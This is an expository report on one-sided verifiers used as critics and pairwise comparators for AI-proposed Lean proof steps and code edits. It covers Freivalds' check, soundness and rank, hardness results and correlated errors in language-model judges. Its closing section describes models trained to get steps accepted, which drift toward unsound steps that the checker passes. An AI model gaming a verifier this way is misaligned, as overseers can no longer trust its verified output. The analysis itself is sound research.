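# Formal verifiers as one-sided critics and pairwise comparators for AI-written proof steps

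## Proof steps, checkers and the two kinds of checking error

A one-sided verifier is a procedure that makes only one of the two possible checking errors. The kind that matters most here never rejects good work but sometimes accepts bad work. Computer scientists have known about such procedures since the 1970s, and language models that write mathematical proofs and programs have given them a new use. At each point in an unfinished proof, a model can propose several next steps, some helpful and some unhelpful, and a mechanical procedure has to pick one before anyone knows how the proof ends. A one-sided verifier can reject candidates individually or compare them in pairs. A short theorem from 2026 quantifies how well it does each.

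### Building a proof step by step

Much of the current work on machine-written proofs uses Lean, a proof assistant that combines a language for stating theorems with software that mechanically checks their proofs. Mathematicians could hardly check some recent proofs any other way. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

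*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a small example to show how a Lean proof grows. Given two natural numbers a and b and a hypothesis h that a = b, the goal is to show that b = a. Together these make up the state, which is the unfinished proof at that point. A tactic is a command that transforms the state. The tactic `exact h.symm` reverses the hypothesis and closes the goal. The tactic `exact h` produces an error because the two sides of h are in the wrong order. The tactic `have h2 := h` produces no error but makes no progress, since it only adds a second copy of the hypothesis. Once no goals remain, Lean assembles a complete proof from the tactics, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks the result.

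From here on, a "proof step" means one such move that a language model proposes at a given state. In a programming task, the state is the unfinished program and the step is an edit to the code.

BFS-Prover-V2, the system in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025), builds proofs step by step. The model receives the current state as text and returns a tactic. Lean runs the tactic, and if it is valid, the model receives the new state. Other systems write the whole proof before submitting it for checking. *Reap* (2026) divides recent provers into these two groups and lists HunyuanProver, REAL-Prover and OptProver with BFS-Prover-V2 in the step-by-step group.

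### Why there are several candidates, and why someone must choose

A language model's output is partly random, so asking it several times at the same proof state can produce different steps and improve the chance of getting a good one. If each proposal independently has a 20% chance of being good, a pool of eight contains at least one good step with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

The same effect appears with whole programs. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. The higher figure assumes that the hidden tests that decide success are used to choose among the attempts, but a working system has no access to those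 tests. The researchers' selection procedure, which relied on language-model judgments, reached 76.4%. Most of the gain was therefore achievable, but only with some way to tell the correct patch from the others.

A prover can avoid the choice to some extent by trying many options. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the prover expands several candidate tactics at a state and backtracks when a branch fails. But with eight candidates at each state, a ten-step proof has 8¹⁰ possible sequences, a little over a billion, so the prover still needs a way to decide which branches to pursue.

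Sampling more steps and seeing which comes up most often does not, in general, help identify a bad step. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple construction in which a model proposes M possible steps equally often and exactly one of them is bad. With M = 100, 99% of the proposals are good. But the distribution of proposals is the same whichever step is bad, so no number of extra samples can identify it. That requires information from another source, such as running the code or using a proof checker.

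### Verifiers, critics and comparators

Here, a verifier is a procedure that takes one step at a given state and returns ACCEPT or REJECT. A critic is a verifier used as a filter, which removes the steps it rejects from the pool. A comparator takes two candidates and selects the better one. This is in one respect easier than a critic's task, because it doesn't require judging either candidate against an absolute standard.

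In reinforcement learning, the word "critic" has another meaning. In *NanoProof* (2026), a recent open prover for Lean, the critic predicts future reward by estimating how much of the proof remains below the current state. A separate part of the system runs every proposed tactic in Lean immediately and discards the invalid ones. This report uses "critic" to mean that immediate run in Lean.

A verifier should accept sound steps. A step is sound, roughly, if it leaves the task completable and brings it closer to completion, and unsound otherwise. Soundness is stricter than legality, which is all that Lean checks when it runs a tactic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) counts any tactic that raises no error as a verified step, and states explicitly that such a tactic may contribute nothing to finishing the proof. The useless step `have h2 := h`, for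 example, counts as verified.

A verifier can therefore go wrong in two ways.

| | Verifier answers ACCEPT | Verifier answers REJECT |
|---|---|---|
| **The step is sound** | correct | false rejection (probability at most γ) |
| **The step is unsound** | false acceptance (probability at most ν) | correct |

The false-rejection rate γ and the false-acceptance rate ν are upper bounds that hold for each given step, so they are stricter than averages. Suppose a verifier always rejects 99 particular unsound steps and always accepts a hundredth. Its average false-acceptance rate over the hundred steps is 1%, but its ν is 1 because it is certain to accept one of them. If a language model produces that step more often than the others, the verifier will accept more than 1% of the model's unsound steps.

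The names of these errors are easy to misread. In the verification literature, a "soundness error" is a false acceptance. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, use the term for accepting an incorrect reasoning step, and "completeness error" for flagging a correct one as wrong. A reader could easily take "soundness error" to mean an error about a sound step, which is the opposite mistake. "Positive" and "negative" are also ambiguous, because papers differ on which event counts as positive. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a false positive is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to economic theory research with language models, treats finding a flaw as the positive event, so the same mistake is a false negative. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), the false-negative rate is instead the share of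 valid solutions that the verifier rejects. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are clumsier but unambiguous.

Balcan and colleagues think false acceptance is usually the worse error, because the system goes on to build on the mistake, whereas after a false rejection it can have the model try again. This is persuasive when another attempt takes little compute and is likely to succeed. It is less persuasive at a hard state where the pool contains only one sound step and the critic rejects it. A prover that can backtrack may also recover from a false acceptance, though it loses the time spent in the dead branch.

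### Two directions of one-sidedness

Some verifiers make only one of the two errors. If γ = 0, the verifier never rejects a sound step, so every step it rejects is unsound. A step it accepts may still be unsound. We call a verifier "one-sided" if γ = 0 and ν < 1.

The further condition matters, because a procedure that accepts everything also has γ = 0. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* compares two ways of using a language model to check solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Each method's threshold was set on 100 valid solutions to keep rejections of valid work near or below 5%. The simpler method collected 16 votes on each solution as a whole. To meet the target, its threshold had to rise above 16 votes out of 16, so it rejected none of the 50 valid test solutions and none of the 58 invalid ones. The other method had the model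 name specific errors, then collected 16 votes on whether each error was real and substantial. It rejected 2 of the 50 valid solutions and 45 of the 58 invalid ones. Those 2 rejections mean the second method is not strictly one-sided, but it is still a useful critic, unlike the first.

A certifier is one-sided in the opposite direction. Every step it accepts is sound, but it may also reject sound steps. An extreme certifier would accept a step only if that step finishes the proof and Lean's kernel approves the result. It would reject every sound step except the last, which would make it unusable as a critic in the middle of a long proof because it would empty the pool at every state.

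The two directions are easy to confuse when a checker works by looking for faults. *Theorist Toolbox* warns that a verifier's failure to break a claim does not certify the claim, and that a flaw shared by the proposing model and the checking model would go unnoticed.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

The classical example of a one-sided verifier comes from the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, who published it in 1977. Someone hands over three n × n matrices A, B and C and claims that AB = C. The obvious check is to multiply A by B and compare. Freivalds' check, in the form that UIUC (2019) teaches it, avoids the multiplication:

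1. Pick a random vector r whose n entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
3. Answer ACCEPT if A(Br) = Cr, and REJECT otherwise.

If AB = C, the two vectors agree for every r, so the check never rejects a correct product. If the check does reject C, anyone can use that r to confirm that C is wrong.

Now suppose the claimed product is wrong. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed C has 51 in place of 50. For r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), so the check accepts. For r = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so it rejects. It also rejects for (1, 1), but it accepts for (0, 0), where both sides are zero. The check misses the error for two of the four possible vectors, so its false-acceptance rate is exactly 1/2.

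The probability of missing an error can never be higher than 1/2. The proof in the University of Washington's *Randomized algorithms* notes uses the difference D = AB − C. If the product is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The check accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero. The i-th entry of Dr is a sum in which the random entry r_j has a nonzero coefficient, so once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one value of r_j makes the sum zero, and r_j takes that value with probability at most 1/2. This makes ν = 1/2 a worst-case guarantee, and some errors are easier to catch. If the second row of C were (42, 49), for example, the check would miss the error only when r = (0, 0), which is one vector in four.

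Repeating the check makes it less likely to accept a wrong product. Suppose we run it ten times, with a fresh random vector each time, and reject the product if any run rejects it. A correct product still always passes. A wrong one passes only if all ten runs miss the error, which happens with probability at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that a product that passed is wrong also depends on how many of the submitted products are wrong. If 99 of every 100 were wrong, ten runs could still let through about one wrong product for every ten correct ones.

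The check also takes little computation. For n = 1,000, schoolbook multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while ten runs of Freivalds' check take about thirty million. Faster multiplication algorithms will not remove this advantage for large matrices, because the check needs on the order of n² operations and OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this result as settling a question open since the late 1960s.

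In complexity theory, the class coRP contains the yes-or-no questions that have a fast randomized check of this kind, which never answers no when the truth is yes. The class RP contains those with a fast randomized check that errs only in the other direction, like a certifier. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that, for one natural way of building up solutions to Boolean circuit problems, a fast one-sided verifier of single steps would put all of NP (the problems whose finished solutions are quick to check) inside coRP, contrary to what most complexity theorists expect. So a quick check of finished answers does not by itself provide a quick check of the steps leading to them.

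### The central result

A one-sided verifier of steps, where one exists, can serve as both a critic and a comparator. Suppose it never rejects a sound step and accepts any given unsound one with probability at most ν. As a critic, it rejects an unsound step with probability at least 1 − ν. A comparator can run it on both candidates, choose the accepted one if the verdicts differ, and toss a fair coin if they agree. When exactly one of the two steps is sound, the comparator picks it with probability at least 1 − ν/2. With a verifier as weak as a single run of Freivalds' check, where ν = 1/2, that probability is at least 3/4.

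Varun Sunkaraneni, Pierfrancesco Beneventano, Riccardo Neumarker, Tomaso Poggio and Tomer Galanti stated the result in May 2026 as a corollary with a proof of a few lines. They first titled the paper *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* and later renamed it *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. Its larger argument requires a signal that favours sound steps over unsound ones, however slightly. The corollary shows that a mechanical check can supply that signal without a stronger model as a judge.

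## What makes a proof step sound

In this setting, a proof step is sound if it is legal, leaves the task completable and brings it strictly closer to completion. This is stricter than the usual definition in logic, which only requires that an inference cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Choosing proof steps requires the stricter definition because a step can meet the usual one and still replace the goal with one that has no proof, or make no progress.

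### One goal and four tactics

Let P and Q be arbitrary propositions. The goal is to prove P ∨ Q ("P or Q"), and the only hypothesis in the state is hq, a proof of Q. Nothing there helps to prove P. Lovett Software's *Advanced proposition world*, a Lean tutorial, sets this as an exercise and warns that one of the two obvious tactics leads to an impossible goal.

Those tactics are `left` and `right`. Proving either side of an "or" is enough to prove the whole statement. Two documentation pages for learners, Formalising Mathematics' *right* and Imperial College London's *left*, explain that each tactic applies a small theorem. `right` uses the fact that Q implies P ∨ Q, so the goal becomes Q, and hq finishes the proof. `left` uses the fact that P implies P ∨ Q, so the goal becomes P, and the proof can go no further, although Lean raises no error.

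A model might also propose `have h2 := hq`, another copy of a hypothesis, which leaves the goal provable but no closer to a proof. Or it might propose `exact hq`, which offers the proof of Q as a proof of P ∨ Q. A mathematician would accept this, but Lean rejects it. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference* specifies that `exact` closes a goal only if the type of the supplied proof matches the goal, and Q is a different statement from P ∨ Q. The tactic `exact Or.inr hq`, which names the missing inference, works.

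| Tactic | Legal | Still completable | Strictly closer | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `right` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `left` | yes | no | no | no |
| `have h2 := hq` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `exact hq` | no | – | – | no |

A verifier has to check a tactic against the current proof state, because the same tactic can be sound at one state and unsound at another. In the next exercise of Lovett Software's *Advanced proposition world*, the hypothesis is P ∨ Q and the goal is Q ∨ P. Starting with either `left` or `right` now leaves a goal that can't be proved, because the hypothesis does not settle which of the two propositions holds. The prover first has to split the hypothesis into two cases and then choose a different side in each.

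Limperg and From (2023) describe Aesop, a Lean tool that searches for proofs by applying a list of rules. They want every rule to be "provability-reflecting", which means that proofs of the new goals always yield a proof of the old one. They call a rule "safe" if it also preserves provability, so that it never turns a provable goal into an unprovable one. Or-introduction, the rule behind `left` and `right`, reflects provability but does not preserve it. After applying an unsafe rule, Aesop keeps the original goal in its queue so that it can try the other side later. It ranks the options by success probabilities that users supply, for example 50% for each side, and does not judge for itself which side has a proof.

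Whether a goal is still provable also depends on what the prover can do next. In *Aesop*, a lecture on the tool of that name, Limperg (2024) distinguishes rules that are logically safe from rules that are safe relative to a given set of rules. Splitting "P and Q" into two goals is always logically safe. But if the only useful rule in the set proves "P and Q" as a whole, the prover can no longer use that rule after splitting the goal.

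### States, valid states and rank

Sunkaraneni and colleagues turn these ideas into a definition that covers proofs, programs and other step-by-step tasks. A task has a set of states, some of which are valid, and it must start in a valid state. Each state s has a set A(s) of available steps, and taking step a at s leads to the state Φ(s, a). Some of the valid states are terminal. Each terminal state produces an output that a final verifier, such as Lean's kernel, accepts.

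A rank function d then assigns each valid state a whole number between 0 and some bound L. Terminal states have rank 0 and all other valid states have rank at least 1. The sound steps at a valid, unfinished state s are

Sound(s) = { a in A(s) : Φ(s, a) is valid and d(Φ(s, a)) < d(s) }.

Every sound step lowers the rank by at least one, so a prover that takes only sound steps finishes within L steps. Validity alone would not guarantee this, because a prover could add h2, h3, h4 and so on forever while the goal stayed provable.

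Formally, "valid" is only a label on a set of states. It means "completable" because of a separate assumption that, at every valid unfinished state the prover can reach, some proposer has a real chance of producing a sound step. A chain of such steps leads to rank 0. The software example uses this meaning directly, so a sound edit keeps it possible to reach a patch that passes the hidden tests and makes progress toward one.

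They leave the choice of rank open, and the choice affects which steps count as progress. For Lean, the size of the smallest missing piece of proof is a better rank than the smallest number of tactics that would finish the proof. In the example, `exact Or.inr hq` finishes the proof in one tactic, so the starting state has rank 1 if we count tactics. After `right`, the prover still needs one tactic, `exact hq`, so the rank stays at 1 and `right` is wrongly treated as making no progress. If we measure size instead, the missing piece at the start is `Or.inr hq`, which has two parts. After `right` it is `hq`, which has one part, and after `exact hq` nothing is missing. The ranks are then 2, 1 and 0, and `have h2 := hq` leaves the rank at 2. The drawback of using size is that the valid states must exclude any whose smallest remaining proof is larger than the bound L, even though a prover with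 enough time could complete them.

In programming, whether an edit is sound depends almost entirely on rank. A later edit can undo an earlier one, so almost any state of the code is completable, and a bad edit is unsound mainly because it takes the program further from a correct patch. Applying the definition to code therefore requires saying what "closer to a correct patch" means, which is harder than counting the missing parts of a short proof.

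### Why a checker of finished proofs is not a checker of steps

Lean's kernel can check any finished proof, however the prover found it, but after `left` the proof is still unfinished. One could try to judge the step by generating completions and sending each to the kernel. If one passes, the task was still completable, but a thousand failures don't prove that it wasn't, because the next completion might pass. Search combined with a final checker therefore tends to produce a certifier of completability, whose acceptances are correct, rather than a critic, which needs correct rejections.

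Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that in some tasks this gap is as wide as possible. Their example is circuit satisfiability. A Boolean circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 0 or 1, and the task is to find inputs that make it output 1. Checking a finished answer is easy because it only requires running the circuit.

Each step in building an answer fixes the value of one input to the circuit. A state is a partial assignment, and it is valid if some way of filling in the rest makes the circuit output 1. The rank is the number of inputs still without a value. Every step lowers the rank by one, so progress is automatic, and a step is sound exactly when it leads to a valid state.

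Now take any circuit ψ with inputs u₁, …, uₘ, and add one more input x₀ to form

C(x₀, u) = x₀ OR ψ(u).

The empty assignment is valid whatever ψ is, because setting x₀ = 1 makes C output 1. After a step that sets x₀ = 0, C outputs 1 only if ψ does, so the step is sound if and only if some input satisfies ψ. Setting x₀ = 1 corresponds to `right` in the Lean example, and setting x₀ = 0 corresponds to `left`. For example, the x₀ = 0 step is a dead end if ψ is "u₁ and not u₁", but it is sound if ψ is "u₁ and not u₂", since u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0 completes the assignment.

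For a large circuit there may be no such shortcut. A hundred inputs have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. A method that could judge the step x₀ = 0 for every ψ could decide whether any given circuit is satisfiable, so judging the step is NP-hard. The problem is also in NP, because a satisfying assignment is a short proof that the step is sound. It is therefore NP-complete, one of the hardest problems in NP. Judging that the step is unsound means showing that ψ has no satisfying assignment, which is complete for coNP, the class of complements of NP problems.

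A randomized critic that is allowed to miss many bad steps would not escape the difficulty. Suppose that a fast critic never rejects a sound step and rejects any given unsound one with probability at least β, where β may shrink as the circuit grows but no faster than one over some polynomial in its size. Repetition strengthens it just as it strengthens Freivalds' check. In T runs, with T equal to (ln 3)/β rounded up, an unsound step escapes rejection with probability at most

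(1 − β)ᵀ ≤ e^(−βT) ≤ 1/3.

If β is only 0.01, for example, 110 runs are enough. This gives a fast randomized test for unsoundness that is never wrong when it answers yes, as RP requires. Since unsoundness is coNP-complete, all of coNP would lie inside RP. Taking complements, this is equivalent to NP ⊆ coRP.

This would also be surprising for a more direct reason. If the critic never rejects a sound step, a single rejection, together with the random bits that led to it, is a short, checkable proof that ψ has no satisfying assignment. Complexity theorists generally doubt that every unsatisfiable circuit has such a proof.

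### What the worst case leaves open

Anyone who relies on a one-sided step verifier has to justify it separately for each task. Ordinary steps may still be easy to judge. The argument applies only to an algorithm that works for every circuit, so it does not exclude a critic that works on a narrower family of tasks. It also assumes one way of dividing the task into steps. If a single step wrote down the whole assignment, the final verifier would also be the step verifier, but proposing a sound step would be as hard as solving the problem.

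Proof assistants have worked under worse theoretical limits for decades. *The Classical Reasoner*, a chapter of the manual for the proof assistant Isabelle, notes that theorem proving in predicate logic is undecidable. By the same construction as before, if the state contains a proof of Q and P may be any statement of predicate logic, no program, however fast, can judge `left` correctly in every case. The chapter then describes tools that prove theorems despite this limit. Limperg likewise reports that Aesop's built-in rules solve most purely logical goals in practice, although they are incomplete even for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". That is a developer's impression, not a measurement, and it concerns finding proofs, whereas a critic needs to recognise when no proof exists.

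In easy cases that skill can take little computation. For a purely propositional goal, a critic could give each proposition a random truth value and reject the state if the hypotheses come out true and the goal false. A provable goal never fails this test. After `left`, the hypothesis is Q and the goal is P, so the critic rejects the state one time in four, when Q is true and P is false. After `right`, it never rejects. It would also never reject the useless copy `have h2 := hq`, because it tests whether the proof can still be completed, not whether the step made progress. With fifty propositions, there might be only one assignment in 2⁵⁰ that exposes a dead end.

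### Judging local correctness instead

Balcan and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring less of each step. Their verifier receives a problem and a chain of reasoning, and a step is correct if it is a valid inference from the problem and the earlier steps. They acknowledge that this definition does not consider whether a step makes progress, which they say matters more in a mathematical proof than when checking that a plan contains no unsafe action.

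One example is a river-crossing puzzle, in which a farmer has to ferry items across without leaving certain items alone together. The verifier accepts any move that obeys the rules, except that the last move must also get everything to the far bank. If the farmer keeps carrying the same item back and forth, the verifier returns YES for each move before the last. If most of the items are still on the wrong side with one move left, it returns NO for every possible move, even though it accepted all the earlier ones.

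This definition lets a person label steps as correct or incorrect from what is already on the page, without solving the rest of the problem, and a learning algorithm can train on those labels. The definition is weaker when Balcan and colleagues use the verifier to improve a weak generator of reasoning steps. They assume that after any correct partial chain it produces, the generator has at least some fixed probability α of producing a correct next step, all the way to the end. Every such chain must then be completable, so a farmer who wanders would break the assumption. They therefore recommend this part of their theory for settings where the labels reflect progress as well as logic, such as a teacher marking homework.

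They also describe a version close to the stricter definition. If each training problem has only a few correct solutions, all known and of fixed length, a partial solution counts as correct when it is the beginning of one of them. Checking against the list of solutions replaces the expert. The fixed length also ensures progress, since every step fills one of the available places. This method requires a complete list of solutions, which is realistic for a small puzzle but not for a theorem with many different proofs, where an incomplete list would cause good steps to be marked wrong.

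The central result about critics and comparators holds under any of these definitions, because its proof uses only the verifier's chances of accepting steps inside and outside the chosen set. If that set is the legal tactics, running each tactic in Lean gives a verifier with γ = 0 and ν = 0. But this verifier accepts both `left` and `right`, so the comparator built from it picks one at random with equal probability. If the set is the sound steps, the same verifier has ν = 1, because Lean accepts `left` every time, and the guaranteed success probability of 1 − ν/2 falls to one half.

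## The one-sided critic and its false-acceptance rate

A verifier can serve as a one-sided critic if it meets a condition that Sunkaraneni and colleagues list as Assumption 3. At every valid, unfinished state s that the prover can reach, there must be a randomized verifier V that runs in polynomial time, answers ACCEPT or REJECT, and behaves as follows for each available step a:

- If a is in Sound(s), then Pr[V(s, a) = ACCEPT] = 1.
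- If a is not in Sound(s), then Pr[V(s, a) = REJECT] ≥ 1 − ν.

### What the assumption requires

The verifier must always accept a sound step. If it runs out of time or meets a tactic it can't analyse, it has to answer ACCEPT, because the step might be sound.

The bound on accepting unsound steps holds for each step separately, and the only randomness is the verifier's own. If the verifier checks the same unsound step repeatedly, it may accept that step at most a fraction ν of the time in the long run.

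The same ν also has to cover every reachable state. The critic from the previous section that tries random truth values has a false-acceptance rate of 3/4 on `left`, but 1 on the useless copy `have h2 := hq`. That one step makes ν = 1 for the whole critic.

The assumption doesn't cover invalid states. After `left`, the goal has no proof, and the verifier may accept any later step, so the critic has to catch a dead end at the step that leads into it.

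Read literally, the assumption allows a separate verifier for each state. Where a state has only a few available steps, that verifier could be a short list of correct verdicts, so the assumption would require almost nothing. It is a substantial requirement only if one program must handle all the states. Sunkaraneni and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their hardness result for circuits.

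### What a verdict is worth

The critic never rejects a sound step, so a rejection proves that the step is unsound. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the step is sound by at least 1/ν, but does not prove that it is.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are sound, and each unsound one has a 30% chance of passing. One run of the verifier passes all 200 sound steps and, on average, 240 of the 800 unsound ones. A step that passes is therefore sound with probability 200/440, or about 45%. After three independent runs, only about 22 unsound steps are left, and the probability rises to 200/222, or about 90%. In general, if a share p of the proposals is sound and every unsound step passes with probability exactly ν, then

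P(sound | m acceptances) = p / (p + (1 − p)νᵐ).

If ν is only an upper bound, the formula gives a lower bound on the probability. This probability also depends heavily on p. At a hard state where 2% of proposals are sound, the same verifier raises it to only 6% after one acceptance and 43% after three.

### Repeating the check

Repetition strengthens any one-sided critic, just as it does Freivalds' check. Suppose we run the critic m times independently and discard a step if any run rejects it. A sound step always survives, and an unsound one survives with probability at most νᵐ. The critic edge rises from 1 − ν to 1 − νᵐ. With ν = 0.3, six runs bring the chance of a false acceptance below one in a thousand.

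A majority vote would not take advantage of the verifier's one-sidedness. Suppose a weak verifier accepts a certain unsound step 60% of the time. With eleven runs, the majority accepts the step with probability 75%, and more runs raise that probability. If a single rejection is enough to reject the step, the probability of accepting it is only 0.4%. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) saw the same contrast when language models graded olympiad proofs in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Majority voting barely changed the results, while rejecting a proof as soon as any run found a flaw improved them steadily.

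The bound νᵐ holds if runs on the same step are independent, even if runs on different steps are not. It also holds under the slightly weaker condition that, after any number of acceptances, the next run still accepts an unsound step with probability at most ν. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) rely on a condition of this kind in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their setting, a person questions a language model about a claim, and each question may depend on earlier answers, so full independence would be too strong an assumption.

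### Checkers that repeat their mistakes

The main objection to this arithmetic is that many checkers are deterministic. A type checker or a fixed set of tests normally returns the same verdict on the same step every time, so its probability of accepting a given unsound step is either 0 or 1. The worst-case rate ν of a deterministic verifier therefore cannot be an intermediate value such as 0.3. If ν is below 1, the verifier never accepts an unsound step, so it is perfect.

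A measured false-acceptance rate of 10% for a fixed test suite means that 10% of the unsound steps tested passed. Rerunning the suite doesn't lower this rate, because the same steps pass every time.

Language-model judges fall between a deterministic checker and an ideal randomized one. Their verdicts vary from run to run, but some errors get through far more often than others. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each wrong answer its own acceptance probability α and initially assumes that correct answers always pass. The fraction of wrong answers that pass all m runs is then the average of αᵐ. For m > 1, this is larger than the m-th power of the average α unless every wrong answer has the same α. The first run removes mostly the errors that are easy to catch, so the errors left for the second run are harder to catch on average.

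The table applies this to the 200 sound and 800 unsound steps from before. All three verifiers have an average false-acceptance rate of 30%. The middle column uses a distribution from Han in which two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Each cell gives the expected number of unsound steps remaining and, in brackets, the share of all remaining steps that are sound.

| Runs | Every unsound step passes 30% of the time | The rate varies between steps | 30% of unsound steps always pass |
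|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 (45%) | 240 (45%) | 240 (45%) |
| 3 | 22 (90%) | 76 (72%) | 240 (45%) |
| 10 | 0.005 (over 99.99%) | 15 (93%) | 240 (45%) |

A single run cannot distinguish the three verifiers. After ten runs, anyone who assumed independence in the middle case would underestimate the surviving errors by a factor of about 3,000. These figures follow from an assumed distribution, and Han tested the method only on simulated data.

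Checking each step twice, on a set of steps known to be unsound, is enough to detect the problem. If 30% pass any one run, about 9% should pass both when the runs are independent, compared with about 15% in the middle column and 30% in the right-hand column. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses pairs of calls in the same way to separate randomness on a single question from lasting differences between questions.

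Finding out whether some errors always pass is much harder. In Han's simulations, errors that pass every time and errors that pass 97% of the time look almost the same after five runs, and the difference becomes clear only at around fifty. The difference matters because enough repetition would catch only the 97% kind.

### Measurements of persistent errors

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that persistent errors are common when language models check proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes an experiment in which the model gpt-oss-120b made 64 judgments of each solution to a set of Putnam problems. As the number of judgments grew, the share of invalid solutions rejected rose and then levelled off, whatever the limit on false rejections. Extra judgments gave a better estimate of how likely the model was to reject a particular solution, but they could not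 change that likelihood.

For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labeled 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to competition problems. Weaker models accepted nearly all the steps. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 86% of the incorrect ones. The labels cover correctness and justification, so a critic that also had to judge progress would face a harder task.

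In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, eight times on the same collection and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This found around 90% of the incorrect steps, so all eight runs missed about one in ten.

The errors also lean towards acceptance in other fields. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. A one-sided critic should err only by accepting, but these models accepted wrong answers too often to be good critics.

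Switching to a different model may help less than one would hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families questions about 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as whether one sentence follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. By a standard statistical measure, the panel was worth about two independent votes. The task is very different from proof checking, and people disagree about some of the pairs. Still, shared errors like these 51 are the ones that matter for a critic, because even a rule that rejects a step when any one model rejects it will accept a wrong step that every model misses.

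### Where new evidence can come from

Sampling more steps from the proposing model does not, in general, supply the missing evidence. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this in Proposition 1, using the construction described earlier, in which one of M equally frequent steps, step θ, is unsound. A would-be critic can be given a description of how the task was built and any number of proposals, but it is not given θ.

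Suppose M = 100. The proposals look the same whatever θ is, so the critic rejects step 17 with the same probability in all 100 versions of the task. Step 17 is sound in 99 of them, and a one-sided critic must reject a sound step with probability 0. It therefore also rejects step 17 with probability 0 in the one version where that step is unsound. The same holds for every other step, so the critic can never reject anything.

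Allowing the critic to reject sound steps doesn't help. It could then reject step 17 half the time, but it would do so equally often whether or not the step was sound.

A comparator fails for a similar reason. Suppose it is given steps 17 and 42. It should choose step 42 more than half the time if θ = 17, and step 17 more than half the time if θ = 42. But it has the same information in both cases, so its probability of choosing each step must also be the same. These two probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot both be above one half.

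The argument assumes that the proposals carry no information about θ. Real models often propose good steps more frequently than bad ones, in which case counting proposals can be useful. The proposition rules out a guarantee that holds for every task and every distribution of proposals.

New evidence has to come from something that depends on whether the step is sound, such as a fresh random test that an unsound step has a known chance of failing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that must meet J requirements. Checking one requirement at random exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J, even though each check is deterministic. With 20 requirements, ν can be as high as 0.95, and it then takes 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing a single fault below 5%. Checking all 20 in order would certainly find the fault, so random checks make sense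 mainly when the list is too long to finish.

A new search for counterexamples can help in the same way if it covers cases the earlier search missed, but repeating the earlier search with the same random seed adds nothing.

Asking a language-model judge a different question can help more than repeating the same one. Huang and colleagues compared twelve readings of a whole proof with a method that reads the whole proof once and then checks its halves and quarters, making at most seven checks in total. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. With GPT-5-mini, a single reading scored 0.78 and twelve readings scored 0.87, while the second method scored 0.85 with a fifth of the computation used for twelve readings. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, the second method scored slightly higher than twelve readings, 0.79 against 0.77.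 The score combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many false acceptances remained.

Voting on specific errors, the method described earlier from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, also helps on harder problems. With false rejections limited to 5% of valid solutions, it rejected 58% of invalid solutions on a set of research-level problems, while voting on whole solutions rejected 36%.

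A judge can also receive information that it lacked. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a pool of software patches fixed and gave the model comparing them access to the code repository. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%.

Adding a different kind of checker is useful if it catches unsound steps that the first one misses. An unsound step passes two deterministic critics only if both accept it. If each critic is one-sided, adding the second cannot cause any sound steps to be rejected.

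### Steps selected or trained to pass

A false-acceptance rate measured on a model's ordinary proposals can underestimate the rate on the steps that a prover eventually relies on. Suppose a deterministic checker accepts 5 of every 100 unsound steps that a model proposes. If developers then train the model to get its steps accepted, it will tend to propose steps like those five more often. Once such steps make up half of its unsound proposals, the false-acceptance rate is 50%, even though the checker hasn't changed.

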